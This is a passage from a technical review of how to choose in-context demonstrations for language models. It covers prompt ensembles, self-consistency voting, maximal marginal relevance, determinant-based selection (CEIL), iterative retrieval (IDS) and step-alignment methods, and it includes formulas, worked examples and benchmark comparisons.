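| One prompt for each approach | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Varied methods helped even within one prompt, where the model solved the problem by every approach instead of choosing one, and a vote decided the final answer. Using a separate prompt for each approach worked better still. In a single response, a mistake in one solution can carry over into the next. Naik and colleagues estimate that this happened in less than 6.5% of cases on AQuA.

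Some of the gain comes from choosing the approaches that did best on a small validation set, rather than from variety. On a graph-colouring test without demonstrations, a vote among three approaches scored 97%, while one plain prompt scored 15%. Even if one correct vote out of three had always been enough to win, the three prompts would have to average at least 32% on their own, so much of the improvement must have come from better instructions.

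### What a majority vote can gain

Using varied prompts helps only if the prompts fail on different questions. Suppose three prompts with different demonstrations each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and we take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one prompt.

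Other patterns of error give results outside this range.

| Errors of three prompts, each 70% accurate | Majority correct |
|---|---|
| No two prompts fail on the same question | 100% |
| Errors are independent | 78.4% |
| All three fail on the same questions | 70% |
| Whenever one fails, exactly one other fails too | 55% |

In the last case, each of the three prompts fails on 30 out of 100 questions, which makes 90 failures. Whenever one prompt fails on a question, exactly one other does too, so the majority is wrong on 45 questions.

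*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for cases in between. If N votes have an average error correlation of ρ between pairs, they count as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6.

### Self-consistency

The votes can also come from a single prompt. A model normally picks each next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Self-consistency*, a method that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, runs the same prompt many times and takes the answer a that appears most often among the m outputs:

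answer = argmax_a Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if output i gives the answer a, and 0 otherwise. The vote counts only the answers, so outputs that reach the same answer through different chains of thought all add to that answer's total.

In one example problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bicycle trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B, picking the most likely token each time (greedy decoding), computed 60 − 20 = 40 without subtracting the last 15 miles. One sampled chain of reasoning computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. On GSM8K, choosing the most common answer from 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

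However, all the samples share one set of demonstrations, so they also share any defect in it. Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the numbers in the demonstrations' reasoning with random ones. This lowered the GSM8K accuracy of LaMDA-137B, another Google model, from 17.1% to 14.9% with greedy decoding. Voting raised accuracy to 23.4% with the faulty prompt and 27.7% with the correct one, so the gap between them grew from 2.2 points to 4.3.

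Drawing more samples from one prompt cannot remove a bias that the samples share. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the answer that the prompt makes most likely. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a particular wrong answer has 50%, the wrong answer will almost always win once there are enough samples.

Dividing the votes equally among several prompts makes the result depend on each answer's average probability across those prompts. Suppose one prompt gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50%. A second prompt gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 20%. The averages are 50% and 35%, so the right answer wins. But if the second prompt's figures are 45% and 40%, the averages are 42.5% and 45%. The wrong answer then wins, although the right answer would have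 won with the second prompt alone.

### Varied prompts compared with repeated sampling

Early comparisons favoured repeated sampling over varied prompts. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 18.6% with a vote over three hand-written sets of demonstrations, 19.2% with a vote over 40 orders of one set, and 27.7% with self-consistency. The comparison was uneven because self-consistency used 40 samples against only three sets of demonstrations, and both varied-prompt methods used greedy decoding.

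*Rationale-Augmented Ensembles* separated the two sources of variety, with 40 votes in every case. One method shuffled the demonstrations, and another replaced one hand-written solution in each prompt with a model-generated solution that reached the right answer. The results below are for PaLM-540B on GSM8K.

| Prompts | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt each time | 56.5% (one answer) | 74.4% |
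| Demonstrations shuffled | 59.6% | 75.4% |
| One solution replaced | 58.9% | 73.8% |

Changing the prompt added 2 to 3 points, sampling added about 18, and doing both was hardly better than sampling alone. The exception was a task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where self-consistency scored 66.9% and replacing one solution gave 65.2%. Replacing every solution in each prompt gave 70.8% with sampling and 72.1% without. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 showed the same pattern, with 55.6% for self-consistency and 67.6% when every solution changed. The prompts varied only in the order of the demonstrations or in their solutions, and the demonstration questions stayed the same.

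In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) varied the questions as well. Their method, DiVeRSe, draws several random sets of demonstrations for each query and samples several answers from each set. Using code-davinci-002 on GSM8K, they kept the total at 100 votes and changed how many sets the votes were split across.

| Sets of demonstrations | Answers from each set | Accuracy |
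|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 76.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 79.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 73.0% |

With code-davinci-002, five sets of demonstrations beat one by 3.3 points. The lead was 3.1 points with text-davinci-002 and 2.4 with the original davinci, two other OpenAI models. Some of the lead may reflect a weak single prompt, since Wang, Wei and colleagues had reached 78.0% with code-davinci-002 using one hand-written prompt and only 40 samples.

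The drop with 100 sets is odd, because if the vote depends on average probabilities, 100 random sets should do about as well as five. Li and colleagues conclude only that combining varied prompts with sampling works best.

The evidence from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, is unclear. With five sets of demonstrations, code-davinci-002 scored 78.8% in one of the paper's tables and 75.4% in another, compared with 77.3% with a single set.

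DiVeRSe's published results also depend on a verifier, a smaller model that Li and colleagues trained to estimate whether a chain of reasoning leads to the right answer. Each chain's vote is weighted by that estimate. On GSM8K, the verifier raised accuracy with five sets of demonstrations from 80.0% to 82.3%. On puzzles about family relationships, using five sets raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 35.6% to 43.8%, and adding the verifier raised it to 95.9%, so most of the improvement came from the verifier rather than the demonstrations.

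### Recent versions of the vote

In *Stable LLM Ensemble*, Niimi (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B rate restaurant reviews from one to five stars. The model rated each review using five prompts, each with one demonstration, and the median rating was the final answer. One version used the most central review from each of five clusters as demonstrations, and the other used random reviews. The scores are macro-F1, which gives each star rating equal weight.

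| Temperature | Random demonstrations | Cluster centres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.596 | 0.557 |
| 1.5 | 0.591 | 0.636 |

Clustering helped only at the higher temperature. Each cell uses only one set of five demonstrations, so another draw might change the ranking. The best version also scored 21% higher than prompts that contained five demonstrations at once. One of its five prompts rated only 27.5% of reviews correctly, but the median of the five ratings was correct for 76.2%. The weak prompt had little effect on the median because the other four did not share its errors.

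*MachineLearningLM* (2025) changes only the order of the demonstrations or their features, shuffling them to make five prompts. It adds up the probability the model gives each label across the five and picks the label with the highest total, so a confident prediction counts for more than a doubtful one.

In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) kept the demonstration questions fixed and varied the method. One prompt shows solutions in words, and the other shows short programs, which a computer then runs. Errors tend to differ between the two methods. Reasoning in words may contain an arithmetic slip such as 53 − 35 = 8, while a program calculates correctly but may divide where it should take a remainder.

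Across five datasets and five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, voting over 40 samples split equally between reasoning chains in words and programs was 85.6% accurate, compared with 84.6% for 40 chains in words and 82.9% for 40 programs. This gain is small, but combining the methods can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If sampling stops as soon as a chain and a program agree, 78.6% of problems need only two samples, and accuracy is still 85.4%. Stopping when two chains in words agreed gave clearly lower accuracy, which suggests that agreement between different methods is better evidence of a correct answer than agreement within one.

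When both methods did produce the same wrong answer, the cause was usually a shared misreading of the question, such as taking the year a company broke even as its first profitable year. Changing the method does not make errors independent if the mistake occurs before the method is applied.

*Model Capability Dominates* found no benefit from varied strategies in AIMO 3, a mathematics competition for AI systems. Different voters received different instructions, such as to try small cases first or to work backwards. No prompt change moved the score by more than about 2 points, whereas replacing the model gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b raised the score from 31.0 to 39.3, with eight votes each. Varied strategies may have failed to help because a strategy that does not suit a problem makes that vote less accurate, which cancels the gain from more independent errors.

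*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) describes a similar conflict in questions with no single right answer. For 73 of 120 such prompts, at least 95% of a small model's samples were so alike that they fell into one cluster, so voting could not help choose between them. The samples that differed were worse. The paper leaves open whether varied prompts could produce answers that are both different and good.

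## Selection rules that score relevance and redundancy together

Voting over several prompts requires generating several answers. A rule that fills a single prompt instead has to balance each example's relevance against how much it repeats the examples already chosen. The best-known rule of this kind, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), comes from document search. *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (Carbonell and Goldstein, 1998) proposed it for collections in which the most relevant documents largely repeat one another.

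MMR builds a list one item at a time. If q is the query and S is the set chosen so far, the rule adds the candidate x with the highest score:

score(x) = λ × sim(q, x) − (1 − λ) × max_{s in S} sim(x, s)

The first term rewards relevance to the query, and the second penalises similarity to the item in S closest to x. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. At λ = 1 the rule is nearest-neighbour selection, and at λ = 0 the query has no effect. The two terms can use different similarity measures.

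Carbonell and Goldstein's evidence for MMR was modest. Five undergraduates tried MMR and an ordinary relevance ranking without knowing how they differed, and four chose MMR for a final search task. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting a search with λ around 0.3 to get an overview, then refining the query and raising λ to about 0.7. When they used MMR to pick sentences for summaries of single articles, the share of relevant sentences did not differ significantly between λ = 1, 0.7 and 0.3, so avoiding repetition had little effect on relevance. MMR's benefit was clearest in summaries of several news stories, which tend to repeat the same background.

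### A worked example

Suppose A and B are two questions about bakers who sell part of a batch, and C is about a grocer who packs oranges. A, B and C have similarities to the query of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70. A has a similarity of 0.95 to B and 0.32 to C.

While S is empty there is nothing to penalise, so MMR starts with the nearest neighbour, A, for any λ above 0. The scores of the other two are then

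B: 0.88λ − 0.95(1 − λ)

C: 0.70λ − 0.32(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.9, B scores 0.70 and C scores 0.60, so B comes next. At λ = 0.5, B scores −0.04 and C scores 0.19, so C comes next. C is less relevant than B by 0.18 but also less redundant by 0.63. B therefore scores higher only when 0.18λ is greater than 0.63(1 − λ), which means λ must exceed 0.63/0.81, or about 0.78.

At λ = 0.5, MMR selects a less relevant example over a more relevant one whenever the drop in redundancy is larger than the drop in relevance. The effect of a given λ depends on how widely the similarities are spread, so a value that works with one encoder may be too high or too low with another.

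MMR never removes an example it has selected. If the nearest neighbour contains a mistake, as the potato questions did for GPT-3, the mistake stays in the prompt, and MMR can only keep out further examples that resemble that neighbour.

### The λ sweep of 2022

Ye and colleagues used MMR to select demonstrations with chains of thought for three OpenAI models of the time. They chose eight demonstrations for each query from a pool of 512. Their main similarity measure was BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. They then varied λ with code-davinci-002 on the datasets GSM8K, ECQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and E-SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

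| Dataset | λ = 1 (relevance only) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 (diversity only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 66.9% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 66.8% | 65.9% | 63.5% |
| ECQA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 77.9% | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| E-SNLI | 75.6% | 76.6% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 74.9% | 75.5% |

Accuracy peaks at 0.5 or 0.6 on all three datasets, where it is 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than with relevance alone. Ignoring the query lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on GSM8K but by almost nothing on the other two. Even there, random demonstrations did about as well as diversity alone, scoring 64.6%, 74.7% and 74.9% in the main comparison.

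The peak is less certain than its position in the middle of the range suggests. On ECQA, accuracy is nearly flat except at λ = 0.5 and 0.6, and it drops 2.4 points between 0.5 and 0.4. A gradual change in the balance should have a more gradual effect. Ye and colleagues note that the sweep used only one pool, so another draw of 512 examples might move the peak. They describe their main comparison as using four pools, but its figures for λ = 1 and λ = 0.5 are identical to those in the sweep, and it is unclear why.

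The gains from MMR were fairly consistent across models. The next table shows averages over the three datasets for two similarity measures. The "language model" measure is the probability that a large model assigns to the query when the candidate example is in its prompt.

| Model | Random | BERTScore, nearest | BERTScore, MMR | Language model, nearest | Language model, MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
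| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| code-davinci-002 | 71.3% | 72.8% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| text-davinci-002 | 65.3% | 67.6% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 70.6% |

MMR beat nearest neighbours in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and similarity measure. Its three losses were all on E-SNLI, by at most half a point. Its lead with code-davinci-002 also held when the demonstrations were shuffled. But changing the similarity measure often mattered more than adding a diversity penalty. With code-davinci-002 on E-SNLI, switching from nearest neighbours to MMR while using BERTScore added 2.2 points, while keeping nearest neighbours and replacing BERTScore with the language model's own measure added 6.0.

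### Reranking a shortlist

Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, tested MMR on newer and smaller open models. They argue that choosing very similar demonstrations is risky because if one doesn't help with the query, the others probably won't either. A set that spans several topics is more likely to contain something useful.

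To choose k demonstrations, the method first retrieves the query's 3k nearest neighbours and then applies MMR to that shortlist. Even at λ = 0, it cannot select an example far from the query, so a strong preference for diversity is less risky than in a search over the whole pool.

The four tasks were entailment (RTE), judging whether a sentence is grammatical (COLA), classifying film reviews by sentiment (SST-2) and sorting questions by type (TREC). The researchers measured similarity with either Sentence-BERT or tf-idf, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. For each combination, they used validation data to pick k from six values between 1 and 10, and λ from 0 to 0.9. The table shows the relative change in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, when MMR replaces nearest neighbours.

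| Dataset | Similarity | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | tf-idf | +2.7% | −0.4% | +1.4% |
| RTE | Sentence-BERT | 0.0% | +2.2% | +3.1% |
| COLA | tf-idf | +8.8% | −0.8% | −1.3% |
| COLA | Sentence-BERT | +9.7% | +2.7% | +0.2% |
| SST-2 | tf-idf | 0.0% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| SST-2 | Sentence-BERT | −0.4% | −0.1% | +1.2% |
| TREC | tf-idf | −2.6% | +3.2% | +8.8% |
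| TREC | Sentence-BERT | +2.9% | +0.5% | −4.2% |

MMR matched or beat nearest neighbours in 17 of 24 cases, and six of the improvements were statistically significant. The median change was small, at about 0.4%.

One of the apparent gains cannot come from diversity. On RTE with tf-idf, Phi-2 scored 2.7% higher with MMR, but both methods used a single demonstration. With k = 1, MMR has no earlier selection to compare against, so it picks the nearest neighbour and the two prompts should be identical. Some other difference between the runs must have produced the 2.7%, which is larger than most of the gains and losses in the table.

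The two largest gains for Phi-2 should also be interpreted with caution. On COLA, Phi-2 did best with one demonstration under nearest neighbours and ten under MMR, so the compared prompts differ in length as well as selection rule. Phi-2 was also weak at this task, with an F1 of 0.326 without demonstrations and at most 0.360 with them.

Kapuriya and colleagues found that when MMR helped, the best λ was usually at least 0.5 and the best k at least 7. A longer list of neighbours can contain more repetition, so a redundancy penalty ought to be most useful when k is large.

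### Average similarity or maximum similarity

Xiao and colleagues use a close relative of MMR that they call TopK-Div. It scores a candidate x as

α × sim(q, x) + (1 − α) × (1 − average_{s in S} sim(x, s))

They set α to 1/2 in their main experiments. The 1 inside the bracket adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it does not affect the ranking. TopK-Div differs from MMR in penalising a candidate's average similarity to the chosen examples rather than its highest.

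When S contains one example, the average and the maximum are equal, so both rules choose the same second example if α equals λ. The two theorems of Xiao and colleagues concern prompts with two demonstrations, so they also hold for MMR.

From the third choice onward, the rules can select different examples. Suppose the prompt already contains A and C, and the candidates are B and a new example, D, both with a similarity of 0.88 to the query.

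| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to C | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

TopK-Div selects B, although it nearly duplicates A, because B is so unlike C. MMR selects D. The average penalizes a near-duplicate of one chosen example less as the prompt fills up. If S has seven members, a candidate that is 0.95 similar to one and 0.30 to the other six has an average similarity of only 0.39. The maximum has the opposite weakness, since it gives the same penalty whether a candidate resembles one chosen example or all of them. Xiao and colleagues did not include MMR in their experiments, so their results don't show which penalty works better.

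Their other method, Div, separates the two goals:

1. Start with one example drawn at random from the pool.
2. Add the example with the lowest average similarity to those already in the subset, and repeat until the subset has m members.
3. For each query, take the k nearest neighbours from this subset.

The subset stays the same for every query. If m equals k, all queries get the same demonstrations, as in Auto-CoT. If m is the size of the pool, Div becomes nearest-neighbour selection. Xiao and colleagues used m = 100, which keeps one example in six from their pool of 600 geography questions but only one in a hundred from their 10,000 reading-comprehension questions. Most of a query's closest neighbours are then unavailable, even if they would have helped. The second step also favours examples unlike the rest of the pool, some of which may be odd or badly written.

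Xiao and colleagues also tried other subset sizes. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 75.0% and 75.9% with subsets of 8 to 200 examples. It scored 73.7% with 500, close to the 73.5% it scored with ordinary nearest neighbours. The best size varied between datasets, and they describe 100 as a compromise.

### Scoring a whole set by its determinant

MMR and TopK-Div judge one candidate at a time. A determinantal point process is a probability model that scores a complete set. Put the similarities between all the examples in the pool into a square table, the matrix L, and let L_S be the part of it that concerns the set S. The probability of choosing S is

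P(S) = det(L_S) / det(L + I)

Here det is the determinant and I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The denominator is the same for every set, so only det(L_S) matters when comparing sets.

For two examples with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 for identical examples and 1 for unrelated ones. If the embeddings are drawn as arrows of length 1, the determinant equals the squared area of the parallelogram between them, which shrinks as the arrows become more similar. With three examples the determinant is a squared volume, and the same idea extends to larger sets.

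This version ignores the query. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, bring in relevance by multiplying each entry of the matrix by the relevance of both examples. If r_i and r_j are the similarities of examples i and j to the query, the score of the pair becomes

r_i² × r_j² × (1 − c²)

With the numbers from the worked example:

- A and B: 0.90² × 0.88² × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.06
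- A and C: 0.90² × 0.70² × (1 − 0.32²) ≈ 0.36

The pair A and C is almost six times as probable, even though C is much less relevant than B. Scores are comparable only between sets of the same size. A alone would score 0.81, more than any larger set containing it, because each added example multiplies the determinant by a number below 1 when the relevances are below 1.

A determinant can also detect redundancy that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose three embeddings lie in one plane at 0°, 45° and 90°. The middle one has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the others, which have a similarity of 0 to each other. MMR would treat the middle example as moderately redundant, but the determinant of their similarity matrix is 0 because the middle vector is a weighted sum of the other two.

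Such an example may not be worthless. A problem that combines two skills may well have an embedding between the embeddings of problems that show each skill alone. When the query needs both skills, the combined problem can be the most useful demonstration, as the calendar experiments suggested. The relevance weights offer some protection, because the combined problem would probably also be the closest to such a query.

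To control the balance, Ye, Wu and colleagues score a set as

(1/λ) × (sum of the relevances) + log det(L_S)

This λ works in the opposite direction from the one in MMR, so a smaller value gives relevance more weight. In the worked example, A and B have a total relevance of 1.78, against 1.60 for A and C. The log-determinants are −2.33 for A and B and −0.11 for A and C. A and B are therefore selected only if 0.18/λ exceeds 2.22, which means λ must be below about 0.08.

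Finding the set with the highest determinant is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. In practice, a program builds the set greedily, adding the example that raises the score most at each step. In the worked example, this method would pick A and then C, as MMR does at λ = 0.5.

### How CEIL learns from the language model

An encoder trained on general text has no information about which demonstrations help a language model. Ye, Wu and colleagues therefore train the encoder behind the determinant, in a method they call CEIL:

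1. For each training question, retrieve the 100 most relevant other examples.
2. Draw 50 random sets of 16 from these 100.
3. Put each set into a prompt and record the probability that the language model gives to the correct answer.
4. Adjust the encoder until sets with higher recorded probabilities also have higher determinants.

The fourth step uses a loss for each pair of sets. If S⁺ did better than S⁻, the loss is

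max(0, (log P(S⁻) − log P(S⁺)) / c + ξ)

The number c is the gap between the highest and lowest log P among the 50 sets. The margin ξ is the difference in rank divided by 50. If S⁺ ranks 1st and S⁻ ranks 26th, the margin is 0.5, and the loss is zero only when log P(S⁺) exceeds log P(S⁻) by at least 0.5c. Subtracting the logarithms also cancels det(L + I), which would be slow to compute for a large pool.

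The experiments mainly used GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, and each prompt contained up to 50 demonstrations. The averages below cover 12 datasets, including film reviews, entailment, factual questions and semantic parsing.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours, untrained BERT encoder | 45.7% |
| Determinant, untrained BERT encoder | 45.4% |
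| Nearest neighbours, EPR encoder | 53.4% |
| CEIL | 56.8% |

EPR, an earlier method, trains the encoder to find single examples that help the language model. CEIL beat it on all 12 datasets. The determinant alone does not seem to explain this gain, because with an untrained encoder it did no better than nearest neighbours.

In a second comparison, Ye, Wu and colleagues used each encoder with both selection rules on six of the datasets, to separate the effect of training from that of the rule. The averages are as follows.

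| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, untrained | 46.8% | 46.6% |
| EPR | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| CEIL | 60.3% | 60.7% |

With the encoder trained by CEIL, plain nearest-neighbour selection scored within half a point of the full method. Most of CEIL's lead over EPR therefore comes from training on whole sets, and little from using the determinant to choose demonstrations. Training on sets may teach the encoder which examples remain useful alongside others, so that its nearest neighbours already form a good combination.

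CEIL also depended on initializing its encoder from EPR's. When training started from ordinary BERT instead, CEIL scored only 41.3% on MTOP, a set of spoken-style commands, compared with 67.4% when it started from EPR's encoder and 52.1% for untrained nearest neighbours. On CommonsenseQA, random demonstrations scored 42.5% and beat every other method, including CEIL at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that the training questions may not contain the knowledge that the queries need.

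Ye, Wu and colleagues used encoders trained for GPT-Neo to select examples for Codex on a version of the calendar task where queries combine creating an event with looking up a colleague. Every prompt included the available combined examples, and the selection rule determined the rest.

| Combined examples | Nearest neighbours, BERT | Nearest neighbours, EPR | CEIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
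| 8 | 40.8% | 35.6% | 42.8% |
| 16 | 46.7% | 38.6% | 48.1% |
| 32 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

EPR did worse than untrained BERT here, although it did far better on the 12 main datasets. An encoder trained to find the single best example may keep returning examples that resemble the same half of the query. CEIL corrects this, but it still needs the combined examples and solved almost nothing without them.

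The trained encoder could work with other language models, as the Codex results show, but it transferred less well between tasks. An encoder trained on entailment, where each input is a pair of sentences, rarely helped on tasks with a single input.

### What each rule costs

With embeddings, the selection rules take little compute compared with running a large language model. In the table below, n is the size of the pool, k the number of demonstrations and m the size of Div's subset.

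| Rule | Preparation, after embedding the pool | Work for each query |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | None | n comparisons |
| MMR or TopK-Div | None | About n × k comparisons |
| Div | About n × m comparisons | m comparisons |
| Determinant | None | n comparisons, then about k² steps for each shortlisted example |
| CEIL | Scoring sets with the language model and training the encoder | Same as the determinant |

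To select eight demonstrations from GSM8K's 7,473 training questions, MMR needs about 60,000 comparisons per query. Kapuriya and colleagues' shortlist of 24 reduces this to about 7,600, barely more than nearest-neighbour selection. Div with m = 100 needs roughly 750,000 comparisons once and then 100 per query, so it needs the fewest comparisons overall when there are many queries.

Ye, Wu and colleagues timed determinant-based selection on 1,101 film reviews. Nearest-neighbour retrieval took 30 seconds in total, and using the determinant to choose from a shortlist of 100 took 36 seconds, about 5 milliseconds more per review. A shortlist of 800 took 118 seconds and raised the average score over six datasets only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

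Training is the most compute-intensive part of CEIL. Scoring 50 sets for each of up to 44,000 training questions takes as many as 2.2 million runs of the language model, and Ye, Wu and colleagues repeated this for each dataset. Shorter prompts may offset some of this compute, since CEIL with 4 demonstrations mostly did better than EPR with 32.

MMR can also become expensive if a large language model measures the similarities. Ye and colleagues estimated that comparing 500 queries with 500 examples would cost $500 at GPT-3's prices in 2022. MMR must also compare the examples with one another, which adds 262,144 pairs for a pool of 512 and would roughly double the cost. BERTScore with MMR nearly matched the expensive measure on average for code-davinci-002, at 74.7% against 75.3%.

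### When the embedding is poor

All these rules compute both relevance and redundancy from similarity scores, so a bad encoder can cause two kinds of error. A rule may rank the wrong examples as relevant, and it may reject a useful example as redundant because its wording is similar to that of another example that needs a different method.

Kapuriya and colleagues found that the effect of adding MMR can depend heavily on the similarity measure. With Llama-3.1-8B on TREC, MMR raised F1 by 8.8% under tf-idf and lowered it by 4.2% under Sentence-BERT. With Phi-2 on the same dataset, MMR lowered F1 under tf-idf and raised it under Sentence-BERT. They suggest that exact words matter in sorting questions by type, and that the smallest model needs more help with meaning, but they did not test this explanation.

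To estimate the effect of a better embedding, Xiao and colleagues took questions about US geography and represented each example by which of 52 words and symbols appear in its correct program. This method can't be used in practice because it requires the correct answer to the query, but it brings similarity much closer to what the task needs. The results are for Gemma-2-9B with four demonstrations.

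| Embedding | Nearest neighbours | TopK-Div | Div |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, Sentence-BERT | 61.1% | 70.4% | 36.3% |
| Contents of the correct program | 79.6% | 84.3% | 54.3% |

With the ordinary embedding, TopK-Div beat nearest-neighbour selection by 9.3 points. The better embedding raised nearest-neighbour selection by 18.5 points and reduced TopK-Div's lead to 4.7. Diversity here seems to have helped partly by compensating for an encoder that ranked the wrong examples first, but the remaining lead suggests that redundancy is a problem even when relevance is measured well.

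A rule's advantage can also disappear when the similarity measure changes. On PRM800K, a set of harder mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B with four demonstrations scored 41.4% with nearest neighbours and 44.8% with TopK-Div when Sentence-BERT measured similarity. With BERTScore, nearest neighbours scored higher, at 45.6% compared with 44.4% for TopK-Div. The test had only 500 problems, so the BERTScore gap is six answers.

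## Selectors that adapt the balance to the task or the query

MMR, TopK-Div and the determinant each use the same balance of relevance and diversity for every query. Qin and colleagues argue that no single balance suits every task. In a pilot test, they gave GPT-3.5 four demonstrations, chosen either by similarity or at random, and took the majority of three answers. Random demonstrations did better on CommonsenseQA (79% against 76%). Similar ones did better on AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic (90% against 88%), and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage (85% against 84%).

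Each score came from only 100 questions, so these gaps are one to three answers. In the larger main experiments, the first two results held, but random demonstrations did very slightly better on BoolQ.

One CommonsenseQA question asks where John will find it hardest to dust. The nearest-neighbour demonstrations were all about dust, and the last had the answer "most buildings". GPT-3.5 gave that answer too, since it was also one of the query's options. With random demonstrations, it correctly chose the attic.

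The choice of demonstrations also matters more for some queries than for others. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of demonstrations for each test query, each with one example per label. They grouped the queries by how often the model answered correctly. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset | At least 75% of sets work | 10% to 75% work | Fewer than 10% work |
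|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 64.4% | 28.1% | 7.4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews, two labels) | 94.0% | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five labels) | 43.7% | 17.9% | 38.4% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 81.5% | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 62.9% | 11.2% | 25.8% |

Better selection could help most on queries in the middle column, which make up over a quarter of TREC but less than 1% of SST-2. Queries therefore differ in how sensitive they are to the demonstrations, but these figures do not show whether the best mix of relevance and diversity also differs.

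### Searching with a draft solution

One way to adapt to the query is to change the text used in the search. A draft solution to the baker's question, for example, would probably mention the subtraction that the question leaves unstated. Qin and colleagues use this idea in Iterative Demonstration Selection (IDS):

1. The model writes a chain of thought for the query without any demonstrations.
2. Sentence-BERT embeds the chain, and the k pool examples closest to it become the demonstrations.
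3. The model answers the query with these demonstrations and writes a new chain.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new chain, usually for three rounds in total. The most common answer wins.

IDS has no weight to set and no explicit reward for diversity. In the comparison below, every method uses GPT-3.5 with four demonstrations and takes a vote over three answers.

| Dataset | Random | Nearest neighbours | MMR | IDS |
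|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.3% | 87.1% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.1% | 75.5% | 78.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 35.4% | 35.6% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.0% | 74.5% | 74.9% | 78.1% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 45.1% | 45.7% | 44.7% | 46.9% |
| AGNews | 87.0% | 89.3% | 87.6% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.9% | 68.1% | 67.3% | 69.8% |

IDS beat both simple methods on every dataset. It needs four calls to the model per query instead of three, because of the initial draft. With GPT-4, on a smaller sample, it averaged 75.4% against 73.9% for nearest neighbours.

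The demonstrations chosen by IDS had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 to the query, between nearest neighbours (0.68) and random selection (0.32). They were also less similar to one another than the nearest neighbours were (0.39 against 0.55). Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that IDS balances similarity to the query and diversity. But the numbers would be much the same if the draft had simply led to more useful examples whose wording happened to differ from the query's.

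IDS still beat nearest neighbours with a single round, so changing the demonstrations between rounds cannot fully explain its advantage. More rounds did not always help, and using a mistaken draft for retrieval can bring up examples that support the same mistake. In the seventh round, 60.4% of the demonstrations had already appeared in an earlier round, and 38.7% had appeared in a prompt that led to a wrong answer.

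### Matching the steps of a solution

A draft solution is still ordinary text, with names and topics that can distract an encoder. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SALA*, reduce each question to a sequence of operations instead:

1. Start with 13 general operations, such as selecting an item, filtering a set and doing arithmetic. A language model reads the training questions and suggests operations that the list lacks, and a filter removes duplicates.
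2. A language model converts every pool question, and later the query, into a sequence of these operations.
3. An encoder turns the description of each operation into a vector.
4. The program aligns the query's sequence with each pool example's and keeps the most similar examples, usually eight.

The alignment method, dynamic time warping, allows one step in a sequence to match several consecutive steps in another. It finds the alignment with the smallest total distance between matched operations. If d is the average distance per match, the similarity is

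sim = 1 / (1 + min(d, 1))

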